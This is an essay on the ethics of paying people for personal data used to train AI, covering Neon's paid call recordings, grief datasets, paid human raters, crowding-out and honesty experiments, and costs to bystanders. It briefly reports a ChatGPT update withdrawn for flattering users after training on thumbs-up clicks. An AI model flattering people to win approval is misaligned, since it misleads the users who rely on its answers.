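In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gave an influential defence of the first step. A price reflects how much people value something, but Anderson argues that goods also differ in the way people should value them. We use a hammer, admire a painting, respect a stranger and love a child. Parents who valued their child only for being useful, as they value a hammer, would be making a mistake, and putting a higher price on the child would not correct it.

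Anderson argues that markets suit things that are properly valued for their use. Someone buying a hammer needn't know the seller or explain why they want it, and can shop elsewhere if dissatisfied. Friends, by contrast, are supposed to care who the other person is and to talk things through when something goes wrong. Anderson is best known for criticizing paid surrogacy, but she does not think money always drives out other ways of valuing. Doctors can take a salary and still care about their patients, provided they choose treatments by medical standards rather than by the fee. So a critic of paid data has to show that the money changes how sellers treat what they sell.

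### A phone call to a friend

At Neon's advertised rate of 50 cents a minute, a half-hour call earns $15. A man might ring an old friend because he is lonely, then sell the recording with her permission. The call would have gone the same way without the money, so it is hard to see how he valued her in the wrong way. But if she says she needs to go to bed and he keeps her talking for another ten minutes to earn $5, he is using her.

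At its top launch rate, Neon paid for up to 100 minutes of calls a day. Paying by the minute encourages callers to prolong conversations and to ring people they don't want to talk to. A flat fee for one call a week would give them much less reason to do either.

Two friends who make a podcast and split the advertising money also sell their conversation. Few people think this ruins a friendship, partly because both friends know they are performing and can still talk privately afterwards. Someone who records every call has no private calls left, so the third and fourth steps of the argument are much more plausible for people who sell all their conversations than for those who sell a few.

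### Grief for an emotion dataset

Handshake recruited actors to improvise emotional scenes, and actors have always performed emotion for money. Few people think a stage actor who weeps in eight shows a week degrades mourning. In ancient Rome, families even hired mourners for real funerals, and spending money on them was a way to honour the dead.

Paying a widow to talk about her husband's death would be different, but even then the payment alone seems a weak reason to object. Joan Didion's bestselling memoir *The Year of Magical Thinking* (2005) is about the year after her husband died, and few readers thought less of her grief because she earned money from it. Didion decided what the book was for and what to leave out.

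Suppose a data marketplace sends the widow's recording back because she didn't cry, or pays a bonus for clips a labeller marks "very sad". She has a reason to produce whatever grief the dataset lacks. This is close to what Anderson fears, because she would be expressing her feelings to meet the buyer's needs. Paying her the same amount for whatever she chose to say would avoid most of the problem.

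### Paying for a judgement or for a verdict

Federal courts in the United States pay jurors $50 a day, which is also the median advertised rate for an hour of AI training work. Jurors get the money whether they vote to convict or acquit, and it helps people who could not otherwise afford a day off work to serve. If a defendant's brother gives a juror another $50 to acquit, he is paying for a particular verdict, and both he and the juror have committed a crime.

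In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates repeats a complaint that the statesman Pericles made the Athenians idle, cowardly, talkative and greedy by introducing pay for public service, including jury duty. Few people would now say this of jurors' fees, but those fees are too small to make jury duty attractive as a job, whereas grading AI answers is a job, and for some graders the main one.

In the $100 vote sale that Brennan and Jaworski defend, the buyer pays for a particular verdict, a vote for one party. An offer of $100 to anyone who turned out, however they voted, would be more like a juror's fee. American law also forbids this in federal elections, so it is stricter about paying voters than about paying jurors.

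A hospital's ethics adviser falls somewhere in between. The adviser's salary doesn't depend on any one piece of advice, but a hospital that dislikes the advice can find another adviser. Companies that pay commercial boards to review the ethics of their medical trials can also go elsewhere. In 2009 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office invented a surgical gel and submitted a fake trial of it to three such boards, and one approved it while the other two rejected it. The approval may have been carelessness, but a company that can choose its board has a reason to choose a lenient one.

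A person paid by the hour to compare two AI answers looks most like a juror. If the developer wants to know which answer the grader finds more ethical, the wage gives the grader no reason to lie. But the way developers choose and check graders can give them one. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described hiring about 40 contractors, partly for how well they agreed with the researchers' judgements. The graders who produced the training data then agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

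Suppose a platform pays $1 for each judgement that matches the majority and nothing for the rest. A grader thinks answer A is more ethical, but expects a 70% chance that most others will choose B. She would earn 30 cents on average by choosing A and 70 cents by choosing B, so giving her own opinion costs her 40 cents, even though the platform never asked her to choose B. Graders face the same pressure, less visibly, if those who often disagree with the others stop getting work.

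Checking for agreement is sensible when there is a right answer, as with tax law, and it catches people who click at random. It can also be legitimate on moral questions if the developer has written a standard and wants graders to apply it, as a teacher marks essays by someone else's scheme. OpenAI's contractors on Project Lily worked partly towards a goal the company had set, which was to make ChatGPT flatter people less. A developer that uses such checks should not describe the result as what people independently think is right. To learn that, it has to pay for dissenting judgements as well.

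Paying by the task encourages graders to rush moral judgements that take thought, even though it doesn't reward any particular verdict. A grader who gets $1 a comparison earns $60 an hour by spending one minute on each, and $20 by spending three. An hourly wage with no quota would remove that incentive, though the developer would get fewer comparisons for its money.

### Whether the meaning of money can change

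In *Markets without Symbolic Limits*, Brennan and Jaworski argue that the meaning of money is a social convention. This is their general reply to what they call semiotic objections, which hold that a sale expresses the wrong attitude. Brennan introduces the anthropological and sociological evidence for their claim in *The Meaning of Money* (2015). The history of life insurance also supports it. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer has shown that many Americans in the early nineteenth century thought it profane to put a price on a death, but that by the end of the century buying a policy had become part of being a responsible father.

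Brennan and Jaworski think people should change a convention if it does harm. One of their examples is the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, who used to honour dead relatives by eating them. Eating the brains spread a fatal disease, so the Fore had good reason to find another way to show respect. Similarly, if people could earn useful money by selling calls and the only objection was that it seems vulgar, Brennan and Jaworski would say we should stop finding it vulgar.

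A convention can still matter while people follow it. A rude gesture is insulting only by convention, but it is still wrong to use it on a neighbour. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Markets without Limits* quotes the book's claim that "you may conscientiously choose to reject the code of meaning" when it is socially harmful. A seller may do so, but can predict that a friend who still lives by the old code will feel betrayed. *Impure Semiotic Objections to Markets* argues that the most compelling objections are those in which the message a market sends causes or amounts to some further wrong. Here the further wrong would be hurting the friend, which the seller could usually prevent by asking her first.

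In *Expressive Objections to Markets*, Layman (2016) accepts that market symbolism varies between cultures and matters less than the benefits of markets. But he replies that the objections Brennan and Jaworski attack are often about how people ought to regard a good, not about symbols. For example, the man who kept his tired friend on the phone for $5 treated her badly even if she never finds out and no convention gives the payment any meaning.

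A further reply, in *Markets, Interpersonal Practices, and Signal Distortion*, is that many kinds of behaviour serve as signals in personal relationships, so there can be a practical reason to keep money out of them. Suppose you think it equally likely that an old friend still cares about you or has lost interest. A friend who cares has an 80% chance of ringing this month, and one who has lost interest has a 10% chance. If the phone rings, the probability that your friend cares rises from 50% to

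0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89%

Then an app starts paying for calls, and the chances of ringing go up to 90% for a friend who cares and 60% for one who doesn't. Now a call raises the probability only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

When an app pays people for their calls with friends, a call becomes weak evidence of affection. This would also happen if the app paid in concert tickets, so the effect doesn't depend on what money means in a particular culture. It depends on how many indifferent people the payment persuades to ring, and a few dollars may persuade hardly any. A friend can also make the call stronger evidence by saying they aren't selling it, if you believe them.

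As Jonker explains, the philosopher Booth argues that anyone who accepts a market price communicates, whatever the conventions, that the good can be compared with other things at that price. A person who sells a call for $15 has therefore accepted that it is comparable with a takeaway dinner. That may be true, but it seems fairly harmless. Courts put a sum on a lost leg when they award damages, and nobody concludes that legs are only worth money. A critic who thinks the comparison is corrupting still has to show that the seller values the call less, or in a worse way, than before.

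### Payment or the recording itself

Some objections to paid recordings apply equally to unpaid ones. Brennan and Jaworski's principle in *Markets without Limits* implies that someone who secretly records a friend and gives the file to a developer has done much the same wrong as someone who sells it.

Recording an intimate conversation does not always degrade it either. Since 2003 the American charity StoryCorps has invited friends and relatives to interview each other, often about illness, love or death, and has archived many of the recordings at the Library of Congress. Participants are unpaid, and many listeners find the results moving. If StoryCorps paid each participant $50 for their time, some people would come for the money, but it is hard to believe that a daughter's conversation with her dying father would become worthless. It would be more worrying if StoryCorps paid people more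 if they cried, or sold the recordings to advertisers.

Advertisers can profit from intimate conversations without paying the people who have them. In *Advertising to the distressed*, a paper on the commodification of mental health data in AI chatbots, Gross and van Kolfschooten (2026) report that about 10% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users turn to it for emotional support, and that more than a million discuss topics such as depression, psychosis and suicidal thoughts. A company that uses those conversations to sell things treats them as a resource, which is what Anderson objects to. Paying the users would not make that worse, except by tempting them to confide more. Unpaid users have not put a price on their own distress, but this seems a minor benefit.

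American privacy law singles out sales. Nielsen (2024), in *Taboo and Technology*, notes that more than a dozen states have given people a right to opt out of the sale of their data, although such sales matter little to businesses economically. This right doesn't stop a company from collecting intimate data and exploiting it in-house. It also concerns companies selling data about other people, whereas Neon users sell their own calls. That difference may matter a great deal to the public. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* suggests that some people may accept selling images of their own face but think it unethical for anyone else to make money from them.

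Payment adds a wrong of its own when it changes how people treat a friend, express a feeling or judge a moral question. This happens when people prolong calls to earn more, are rewarded for crying or are penalised for dissent. Most of the remaining discomfort is about who hears the recordings and what they do with them, which a ban on payment would not address.

### British attitudes to selling emotional data

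*Blurring the moral limits of data markets*, by Vian Bakir, Alexander Laffer and Andrew McStay, draws on a survey of what the public thinks of such sales. A polling company questioned 2,070 adults online between 29 September and 1 October 2021 (Bakir, McStay and Laffer, 2024, *UK Attitudes Towards Personal Data Stores and Control Over Personal Data, 2021*). The survey asked about hypothetical sales through a personal data store, an app that lets people keep their data and decide who gets it. Cufflink, a Welsh company developing such an app, was a partner in the project, and the research informed its product.

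The survey first asked how comfortable people were with selling data about their emotions, moods and mental wellbeing in most circumstances, and which kinds of data they would sell. It then asked whether they would sell emotional data, taken from social media posts or wearable devices, to the National Health Service for research on mental wellbeing, and whether they would sell it to the advertising industry. People could choose to sell anonymous data or get more money for data that identified them. Another question listed more possible buyers, and the last listed three benefits of selling and three concerns and asked people which they agreed with more.

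The researchers added the questions about buyers because people in earlier focus groups were willing to sell to some organisations but not others. The survey found similar variation, and Emotional AI Lab's *Personal data stores* describes the British public as having "mixed feelings" about storing, sharing and selling such data.

Bakir and colleagues think Sandel's argument is valuable for protecting the freedoms of people least able to protect themselves, such as the poor. This view fits Sandel's fairness objection better than his corruption objection, since a sale that corrupts intimacy does so whatever the seller's income. They also think that the context in which a buyer uses the data makes the moral limits of the market less clear. This is a problem for anyone who thinks emotional data is the wrong kind of thing to sell regardless of how it is used.

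The survey's questions about emotional data all concerned selling it. People who refused might have been equally unwilling to give the data away, in which case they objected to sharing it, not to being paid. An earlier British survey suggests that objecting to sharing is common. Technology and Society's *Hello Automated Empathy* reports that in 2020, 66% of people completely rejected the use of data about emotions for political advertising on social media, although nobody had proposed to pay or charge them. Researchers could separate the two objections by offering one group money for a recording, asking another to donate it to the same organisation for the same purpose, and comparing the refusal rates.

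The first step of the corruption argument is about how people ought to value a good. No survey can establish that, because majorities can be wrong, and have approved of slavery. A survey is much better evidence of what a sale expresses, because if the meaning of money is a convention, as Brennan and Jaworski say, it depends on what people take it to mean. Even this evidence goes out of date, and the British respondents answered more than a year before most people had heard of ChatGPT. Their answers also concerned data stores and advertisers, not apps that buy phone calls to train AI.

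Surveys can also show which rules would make a disputed market acceptable to the public. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2026), in *The Morality of Market Exchanges*, find that support for different policies depends on how people weigh autonomy, fairness and efficiency, and on whether the rules can separate paying suppliers from deciding who gets the good. With kidneys, for example, a government could pay the donor and still give the organ to the sickest patient. A comparable rule for emotional data would let a public body pay people for recordings and share them only with researchers who have an approved purpose. That would reassure someone who objects to advertisers using the recordings, but not someone who thinks people should never earn money from grief.

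## Whether payment drives out giving and lowers honesty

In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss compared Britain, where people gave blood for free, with the United States, where blood banks bought much of theirs. His moral case against buying blood rested partly on two factual claims. The first was that payment makes people less willing to give blood for free, so a country that introduces it could end up with less blood. The second was that payment lowers the quality of the blood, because sellers, unlike volunteers, lose a fee if they admit to having had hepatitis.

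Payment might reduce both giving and honesty when people provide data, too. People who would gladly have given a recording to a research project could lose interest once recordings have a price, and people who are paid for their opinions could make them up.

Some economists doubted that payment drives out giving. Kenneth Arrow could not see why being able to sell blood should stop anyone from giving it. One answer is that people give partly to show themselves or others that they are generous. If a clinic pays $7, giving blood becomes weaker evidence of generosity, just as a paid call is weaker evidence of affection. Turning down the money doesn't fully solve this, because the donation then looks like a gift of $7.

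Psychologists have a different explanation. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1973 experiment in which researchers promised some preschool children a reward for drawing, which they already enjoyed. After the rewards stopped, these children drew less in their free time than children who had received nothing or a surprise reward. The promise may have led them to think they drew for the reward, or made drawing feel like a duty.

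Payment attracts some people and may put off others who would have given for nothing, so the total can go up or down. Suppose 40 people in 100 would give blood for nothing. If a payment puts off 15 of them and attracts 5 others, 30 give. If it puts off the same 15 but attracts 25 others, 50 give. So a rise in the total doesn't prove that payment put nobody off.

### Blood and electric shocks

More than thirty years after Titmuss's book, Mellström and Johannesson's *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* reported what they described as the first experimental test of his claim about supply. They asked 262 students in Gothenburg who were not blood donors to take the health examination that Sweden requires of new donors. They randomly assigned each student to be offered no payment for taking it, 50 kronor (about $7), or a choice between keeping 50 kronor and giving it to a children's cancer charity.

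Without payment, 43% agreed, compared with 33% with payment and 44% with the charity option. These differences could be due to chance. Among women, however, 52% agreed without payment, 30% with payment and 53% with the charity option, and the drop with payment was statistically significant. About a third of men agreed whatever the offer.

The result for women fits the idea that people want to show generosity, since giving the money to sick children shows it again. Of the 26 women who agreed under the charity option, 20 gave the money away. But the researchers had not predicted a difference between the sexes, and the effect of payment on women fell just short of statistical significance after controlling for field of study. They also excluded the 98 students who already gave blood, so the experiment cannot show how payment affects regular donors.

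Steward, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Incentives and prosocial discomfort*, offered 31 people uncomfortable electric shocks to the forearm that would earn up to $20 for a charity. In one phase the participants got nothing for themselves, and in the other they could also earn up to $10. Each made 210 choices, and the researchers carried out one from each phase.

Overall, pay made people more willing to accept a shock, although $2 sometimes made no difference or made them less willing. Pay also made the size of the donation matter less. People may still have cared as much about the charity, because someone who would take the shock for $10 alone doesn't need a donation to persuade them. Participants accepted about 81% of the offers that included any money, so there were few refusals for a larger donation to change.

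Other choices in the experiment are harder to explain this way. Some offers in the paid phase paid the participant $0, which made them identical to offers in the unpaid phase. People accepted these offers less often in the paid phase, especially if they had started with it. Perhaps the money had changed how they thought about helping, or perhaps $0 was a disappointment after $10. Steward and colleagues treat the effect of the order as tentative because only about half of the 31 people experienced each order.

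### Paying for data people might have given

Germany's Corona-Warn-App recorded which phones had been close to one another, to warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. In the summer of 2020, about a month after its launch, researchers offered it to students in Passau. *Data Donations for Digital Contact Tracing* reports the results for 173 students who didn't already have it. Some got nothing for installing it, some got €10 at once, and some got €10 only if they kept its contact logging on for at least 12 of the first 14 days. Another group could keep the €10 or give it to charity.

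Payment did not reduce data sharing in this study, at least at first. After two weeks, 19% of the unpaid group were sharing data, compared with about twice that percentage of those who got €10 immediately and 58% of those who had to wait for it. The option to give the money to charity did not lead more students to share data, and only 12% of those who had the option used it.

Eight months later the three figures were 17%, 20% and 29%, too close to tell apart in groups of 35 to 52 people. Nearly four in five of the students who had installed the app for an immediate €10 had stopped sharing, compared with two in five of the unpaid installers. Many complained that they had to keep Bluetooth on, or saw little benefit. The payments had mostly produced a few weeks of data from people with little interest in the app.

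Another 169 students already had the app before the trial, and some of them also got the €10. They are closer to the volunteers Titmuss worried about. Eight months later, those who got the money were as likely to be sharing data as those who did not.

In *Doing Good rather than Doing Well*, Gaulin, Seegert and Yang (2021) ran a series of trials to recruit tens of thousands of households in Utah for random Covid-19 testing. They conclude that money by itself can easily backfire and works much better alongside the right message. Appeals to people's identity, or to their wish to look good, had roughly ten times as much influence as money.

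In *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024), Berke, Mahari and colleagues had 6,325 people download about five years of their Amazon purchases and then asked them to share the file. Everyone earned $1.50 for the survey whether they shared or not. Some could also earn a bonus of 5, 20 or 50 cents for sharing, and others read that their data would serve the public good.

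With no bonus, 76.5% of people shared their purchase data. A 5-cent bonus did not raise that figure, but a 50-cent bonus raised it to 83%. Letting people look through their data before deciding worked about as well as extra money, since 83.4% of those who saw their purchases shared them for 20 cents. With both the preview and the 50-cent bonus, 88.8% shared. The bonuses had no detectably stronger effect on poorer people, though 50 cents is a weak test of whether payment sways them more.

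For *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data*, Alizadeh and Gilardi (2025) ran two experiments, each asking 1,250 Americans for their archives from the social network X. Some could donate the archive to researchers, and others could sell it for between about $0.25 and $2. In the first experiment, the chance to sell raised willingness to share by 12 to 25 percentage points, and a higher price range made no further difference. The researchers told participants only afterwards that they would not collect the archives, so nobody had to complete the upload, a step at which many people would probably have given up.

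People's predictions about their own behavior are a poor guide here. In the German study, the share of students who said they would install the app for nothing was 2.3 times the share who did. In the Amazon study, extra money had about six times as much effect on what people did as on what they said they would do, although the researchers asked the hypothetical question only of people who had just refused. In both studies, people predicted they would be less interested in money, or more generous, than others in the same position were. Surveys about selling emotional data may mislead in the same way.

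### Why the results conflict

Very small payments seem to do worst. A $10 payment made people accept a shock, but $2 sometimes didn't, and 50 cents brought in more Amazon data, but 5 cents didn't. Mellström and Johannesson cite an earlier experiment in which students scored lower on an IQ test when they got a small fee for each right answer, while a larger fee seemed to improve their scores. A token sum may make an act look like a sale without making the sale attractive. But size can't be the whole explanation, because sums below $1 made people more willing to hand over their X archives.

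The setting probably matters too. Most people in the Amazon and X studies came from websites where they take surveys for money, so a request to work for nothing was unusual. The Swedish students knew they were coming to a session about blood donation, and about a quarter of those who came were already donors.

*Data Donations for Digital Contact Tracing* suggests a further explanation, based on work by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole. Some people do good to stand out, and being paid makes their act look less generous. Others do good to avoid looking selfish, and installing the app achieves that whether or not they are paid. People admire blood donors, but many Germans in 2020 may have seen installing the app as the minimum expected of them. An earlier study found that payment weakened people's own motives for giving genetic data to hospitals, which is also more unusual than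 installing the app. However, this explanation came after the results, and nobody has yet tested it by changing how admirable the same gift of data looks.

None of these experiments involved private calls or recordings of grief. Crowding out is also a weak objection to an app like Neon, because hardly anyone was giving AI companies their phone calls before it offered to pay. The objection is stronger where volunteers already do the work. If companies started paying people $20 an hour to read books aloud, some of LibriVox's volunteers might feel foolish for doing it for free and stop, and the public would lose recordings that anyone can use.

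### Lying to qualify

Titmuss's claim about quality depends on whether people will lie for a fee. Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility*, tested this on 2,275 American adults without having to identify individual liars. They offered $5, $10 or $20 for a one-minute survey about vaccines. Some people qualified only if they had received a flu vaccination in the past six months, and others only if they had not. A control group got $5 and had no reason to lie about vaccination.

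In the control group, 52.2% reported a recent flu vaccination. Among people who needed one to earn $5, the figure was 63.1%. If the groups were otherwise alike, 47.8% of the second group did not really qualify, and the share of them who lied was

(63.1 − 52.2) / 47.8 ≈ 23%

When people had to be unvaccinated to qualify, the share who said they were vaccinated fell below 52.2%. Across the six groups with something to gain by lying, between 10.5% and 22.8% of those who didn't qualify lied. People offered $20 lied no more often than people offered $5.

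The control group also got $5, so the experiment does not show that payment in general makes people dishonest. People lied when the money depended on a particular answer. Titmuss's blood sellers had the same incentive, because their fee depended on saying they were healthy. Al and colleagues worry about the same thing in medical trials, where someone who hides an illness to get a place may be seriously harmed.

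Holly Fernandez Lynch argues in Penn LDI's *Payment, Lying, and Research Eligibility* that researchers should not start by cutting payment, because doing so may not reduce lying and may be unfair to participants. She would rather rely on facts that researchers can check, such as whether a blood test shows hepatitis. But the sums in the survey were small, and more people might lie for the few thousand dollars a drug trial can pay.

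*Digital Deception* describes a 2024 comparison in which a $15 reward brought in 142 genuine survey responses in 17 hours, while an unpaid version got 24 in 60 hours. But rewards also attract survey bots and organised fraud, so a buyer who pays has to spend more on checking.

Data marketplaces can verify some kinds of data more easily than others. An iris scan is hard to fake in front of a company's own scanner. A marketplace can check whether a recording is clear, but it may not be able to tell whether a widow's grief is real or whether the friend on the line consented. Preference data is harder still to verify, because only the seller can know their real opinion.

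### Raters who rush, guess or ask an AI

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* why a developer can't easily tell a careless rater from an unusual one. Two careful people can disagree about which answer is kinder, so there is no correct label to check against, as there is for a photograph of a cat. The developer also can't judge a rater by how the model turns out, because its training data comes from many people and other AI models.

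The usual remedy is to hide questions with obvious answers among the real ones and pay a bonus to raters who answer them correctly. Raters can respond by reducing their effort until they only just expect to pass. In Liu and colleagues' mathematical model, the uncertainty about whether a rater passes then falls roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of hidden questions. Going from 25 to 100 hidden questions cuts the uncertainty by a factor of only about 2.4. The uncertainty would fall far faster if raters did not adjust their effort.

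The researchers also gave 90 paid raters hidden check questions. Raters who missed at least one did worse on the rest of the task, and check questions that looked like ordinary comparisons separated good raters from bad ones better than an instruction to "select the first option". *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes checking whether raters agree with their own earlier answers instead of with an expert's. This avoids penalizing unusual opinions, but a rater who always picks the longer answer would also pass.

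How developers recruit raters also affects quality. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic built an early preference dataset with workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and selected the most prolific without filtering them for agreement. This avoided the pressure to conform that comes from choosing raters who agree with the company. But a worker can become prolific by being diligent or by being quick. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement between raters, notes that flat payments per item reward speed and leave careful workers with very low hourly earnings. Bonuses for accuracy can help if the task has clear standards.

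Some raters have no opinion to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of research showing that people often answer survey questions they have never thought about, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They looked for very inconsistent raters in two datasets of judgements about AI answers. Removing those raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

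That shows the verdict often depended on raters who may have had no settled view, though it doesn't prove the remaining raters were right. Those without a settled view weren't necessarily dishonest, and unpaid people also answer opinion polls without one. Payment makes the problem worse if a rater earns nothing for saying "I don't know".

Other raters may use a chatbot to choose their answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed answers written by AI. It also cites a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40% of such workers used AI to write, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on one platform admitted doing so. These figures are for written answers, where an odd style can reveal the use of AI, but a rater who asks a chatbot whether A or B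 is better and clicks on its choice leaves no such trace.

People also use AI to answer questions for them when they aren't paid by the task. Nine of the 155 researchers who volunteered for a survey about this problem said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

### Paid raters compared with volunteers

Santy and colleagues argue that paid data work gets stuck in a cycle in which workers lose interest, platforms add rewards and controls, and workers respond by looking for faster ways to finish. They contrast this with Wikipedia and Reddit, where people write good material without pay. But Wikipedia's editors choose subjects they care about, and few would volunteer to compare large numbers of answers on a subject like car insurance. To show that payment itself lowers quality, researchers would have to give similar people the same comparisons and randomly choose whom to pay. *Reinforcement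 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, still lists the comparison between paid and volunteer raters as an open question.

Unpaid ratings have also caused problems. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered people too much. The company said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had probably contributed. Presumably most of those users sincerely liked the flattering answers.

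Better evidence comes from studies of raters recruited and paid in different ways, though they did language tasks rather than giving preferences. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people to judge whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 online workers, which raised the cost from $40.98 to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 and were more accurate than online workers who called themselves experts in English. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which involved sorting texts into categories, 165 online workers agreed with earlier human coders less than AI models did. Neither study varied pay alone, so the differences may come from who the workers were or how closely they were supervised.

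### What bad ratings do to a model

Suppose a careful rater would pick answer A over answer B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2 between their scores in the reward model. If raters answer only a share c of questions with care and click at random on the rest, they pick A with probability

0.88c + 0.5(1 − c)

If 70% of ratings are careful and the rest are random clicks, about 77% of ratings favor the better answer, and the reward model learns a gap of roughly 1.2 between the two answers' scores instead of 2. Random clicking weakens the preference the model learns but doesn't reverse it, and a developer can partly make up for this by buying more ratings.

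Shortcuts are more dangerous when many raters take the same one. Suppose a user asks whether a failing marriage can be saved, and 60% of people who read both answers carefully prefer a frank one to a longer, more comforting one. If 30% of raters pick the longer answer without reading either, because they assume the developer wants it, the frank answer gets only 42% of the votes (60% of the remaining 70%). The reward model then learns to score comforting answers higher. Buying ten times as many ratings from similar raters would only make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

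If the 30% ask a chatbot instead, the new model learns the older model's preferences, and the developer may believe the new model has learned people's values. A bag of infected blood harms the patients who receive it, but what a reward model learns can affect every answer to similar questions, for hundreds of millions of users. Those users cannot see that the advice reflects a rushed rating.

Developers benefit from honest ratings because careless ones make their product worse. Besides paying by the hour, they can include hidden check questions with obvious answers. For moral questions, it would help to pay the same for "no preference" as for a choice. Some raters would click "no preference" all day, but a developer can spot that far more easily than an invented opinion.

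## Costs to people who sold nothing

Someone who sells a recording of a phone call also reveals information about the person on the other end. Economists call this a data externality, meaning a cost or benefit that one person's sale of data has for people who had no part in it. The seller's consent doesn't cover the costs to those people, and paying the seller more doesn't remove them.

### The other end of the call

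When it launched, Neon recorded both voices on a call if both people had the app, and otherwise only its user's. According to iDrop News' *This App Records and Sells Your Calls*, Neon paid 30 cents a minute for calls between users and 15 for other calls, which gave people a good reason to sign up their friends. If Ramelio Hill sold at those rates, his average of 30 cents means the people he called had the app too.

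Neon left out non-users' voices to avoid breaking interception laws, heise online reports. Jennifer Daniels, a privacy lawyer, interpreted it the same way in Blank Rome's *Neon, the No. 2 Social App on the Apple App Store*. Another lawyer, Peter Jackson, suspected that Neon might be recording whole calls and removing the other person only from the transcript, according to The American Bazaar. The files that leaked in 2025 count against that suspicion, since CyberInsider's *Call recording app Neon exposed all user communications in major leak* describes audio of Neon users only. But the leak also exposed the phone numbers of both people on a call. If a seller asks "so the lump is malignant?", the recording can reveal the other person's diagnosis even without their voice, and the phone number can identify them.

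Recording only one side also fails to protect other people when the conversation is in person, because a microphone picks up everyone in the room. This seems to have happened with the in-person conversations among the leaked transcripts. TechRadar's *This viral app paid users to sell their private phone calls* reports that Neon apparently didn't alert anyone on a call that it was recording.

American law on recording conversations varies by state. Arkansas requires only one participant's consent, which can be that of the person recording, while California requires everyone's consent for a confidential conversation or a mobile phone call, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The same organisation's *Telephone and electronic communications* says that a recorded warning is enough in Connecticut and that Delaware's laws contradict each other. Federal law also requires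 only one person's consent, and it matters mainly where a state's own law is weaker or missing. The Minnesota State Bar Association's *iRecorded a private conversation* (2019) warns that courts disagree about which state's law governs a call between a state that requires one person's consent and a state that requires everyone's.

A spoken warning at the start of each call, like the ones call centres play, would remove most of this uncertainty. Neon would lose only the calls in which the friend hangs up, which are the ones it has least right to sell.

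Selling a recording may still wrong the person in it, even when the sale is legal. In Arkansas, a man may record his sister telling him about her miscarriage, and the recording rules cover who agreed to the recording, not whether he keeps or sells it. But selling it would still betray her confidence.

### Families, customers and colleagues on film

Yang reports in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* that Micro1, a California company, has about 4,000 people filming their housework in 71 countries. Together they send it more than 160,000 hours of footage a month, or about 40 hours each. If two other people live in each home, about 8,000 people have to avoid a camera for 40 hours a month or be recorded. Micro1's vice president of robotics data said the company hadn't "even gotten to human interactions" yet.

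Video recorded at work captures even more people. Shao notes that recordings like those Memories.ai sells can include coworkers and passers-by. In May 2026, representatives of Instawork offered vendors at a busy Bengaluru market money to work with an iPhone strapped to their heads. According to Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026), the representatives explained the project aloud and nobody signed anything. Since even the vendors got nothing in writing, it is unlikely that anyone asked their customers for permission to film them.

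Shift, a platform run by the German company MicroAGI, offers people free cleaning and cooking if the staff can film the work. A cleaner told a reporter from The Free Press not to worry about the camera, because "your face will get blurred out". Blurring makes it harder to recognise someone in a leaked clip, but it doesn't hide a voice, a prescription on the counter or the layout of a flat. The reporter had agreed to the arrangement, but a flatmate who came home early would not have.

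Project Aria, Meta's programme for researchers who use its recording glasses, has much stricter rules. Researchers may not film in a private home unless everyone in the household consents, and they must stop when a bystander asks. A marketplace could adopt both rules and use software to enforce part of them. The app that one Chennai housewife uses to film her chores already plays a loud "hands not detected" warning when she records badly. An app that can detect hands could also pause when it detects a face.

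Recording laws protect families less than they protect callers. Arkansas makes it a felony to film someone secretly in a private area, but a camera worn on the forehead is hardly secret. But if the camera also records sound and picks up the wearer's husband talking to their son in the next room, her consent doesn't cover that recording, even in Arkansas, because she isn't part of the conversation.

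### Two twins and a developer

In 2018 Californian police caught Joseph DeAngelo, a serial murderer who had escaped them for decades, because distant relatives had put their DNA on a genealogy website. He had uploaded nothing. Data about some people can in this way expose others who resemble them but aren't in the data.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how this affects prices. In a version of its model, Anna and Beth are twins, and each has a trait that a developer wants to know. Each trait has a variance of 1, and the two traits have a correlation of r. The developer's uncertainty about a trait is the average squared error of its best guess, which is also 1 before it buys any data. A twin who sells her data reveals her trait plus random noise with a variance of 1.

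If only Anna sells, the developer's uncertainty about her falls by 1/2. If only Beth sells, it falls by r²/2, because Beth's data is a less reliable guide to Anna. If both sell, it falls by

2 / (4 − r²)

This is less than the sum of the two separate reductions, because much of what Beth's data reveals about Anna is also in Anna's own data. Suppose r = 0.9, roughly the correlation between the heights of identical twins. Suppose also that each twin would pay $150 to stop the developer from learning her trait exactly, and proportionally less to stop it from learning part of it.

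| Who sells | Uncertainty removed about Anna | Anna's loss of privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | $0 |
| Only Anna | 0.50 | $75 |
| Only Beth | 0.41 | $61 |
| Both | 0.63 | $94 |

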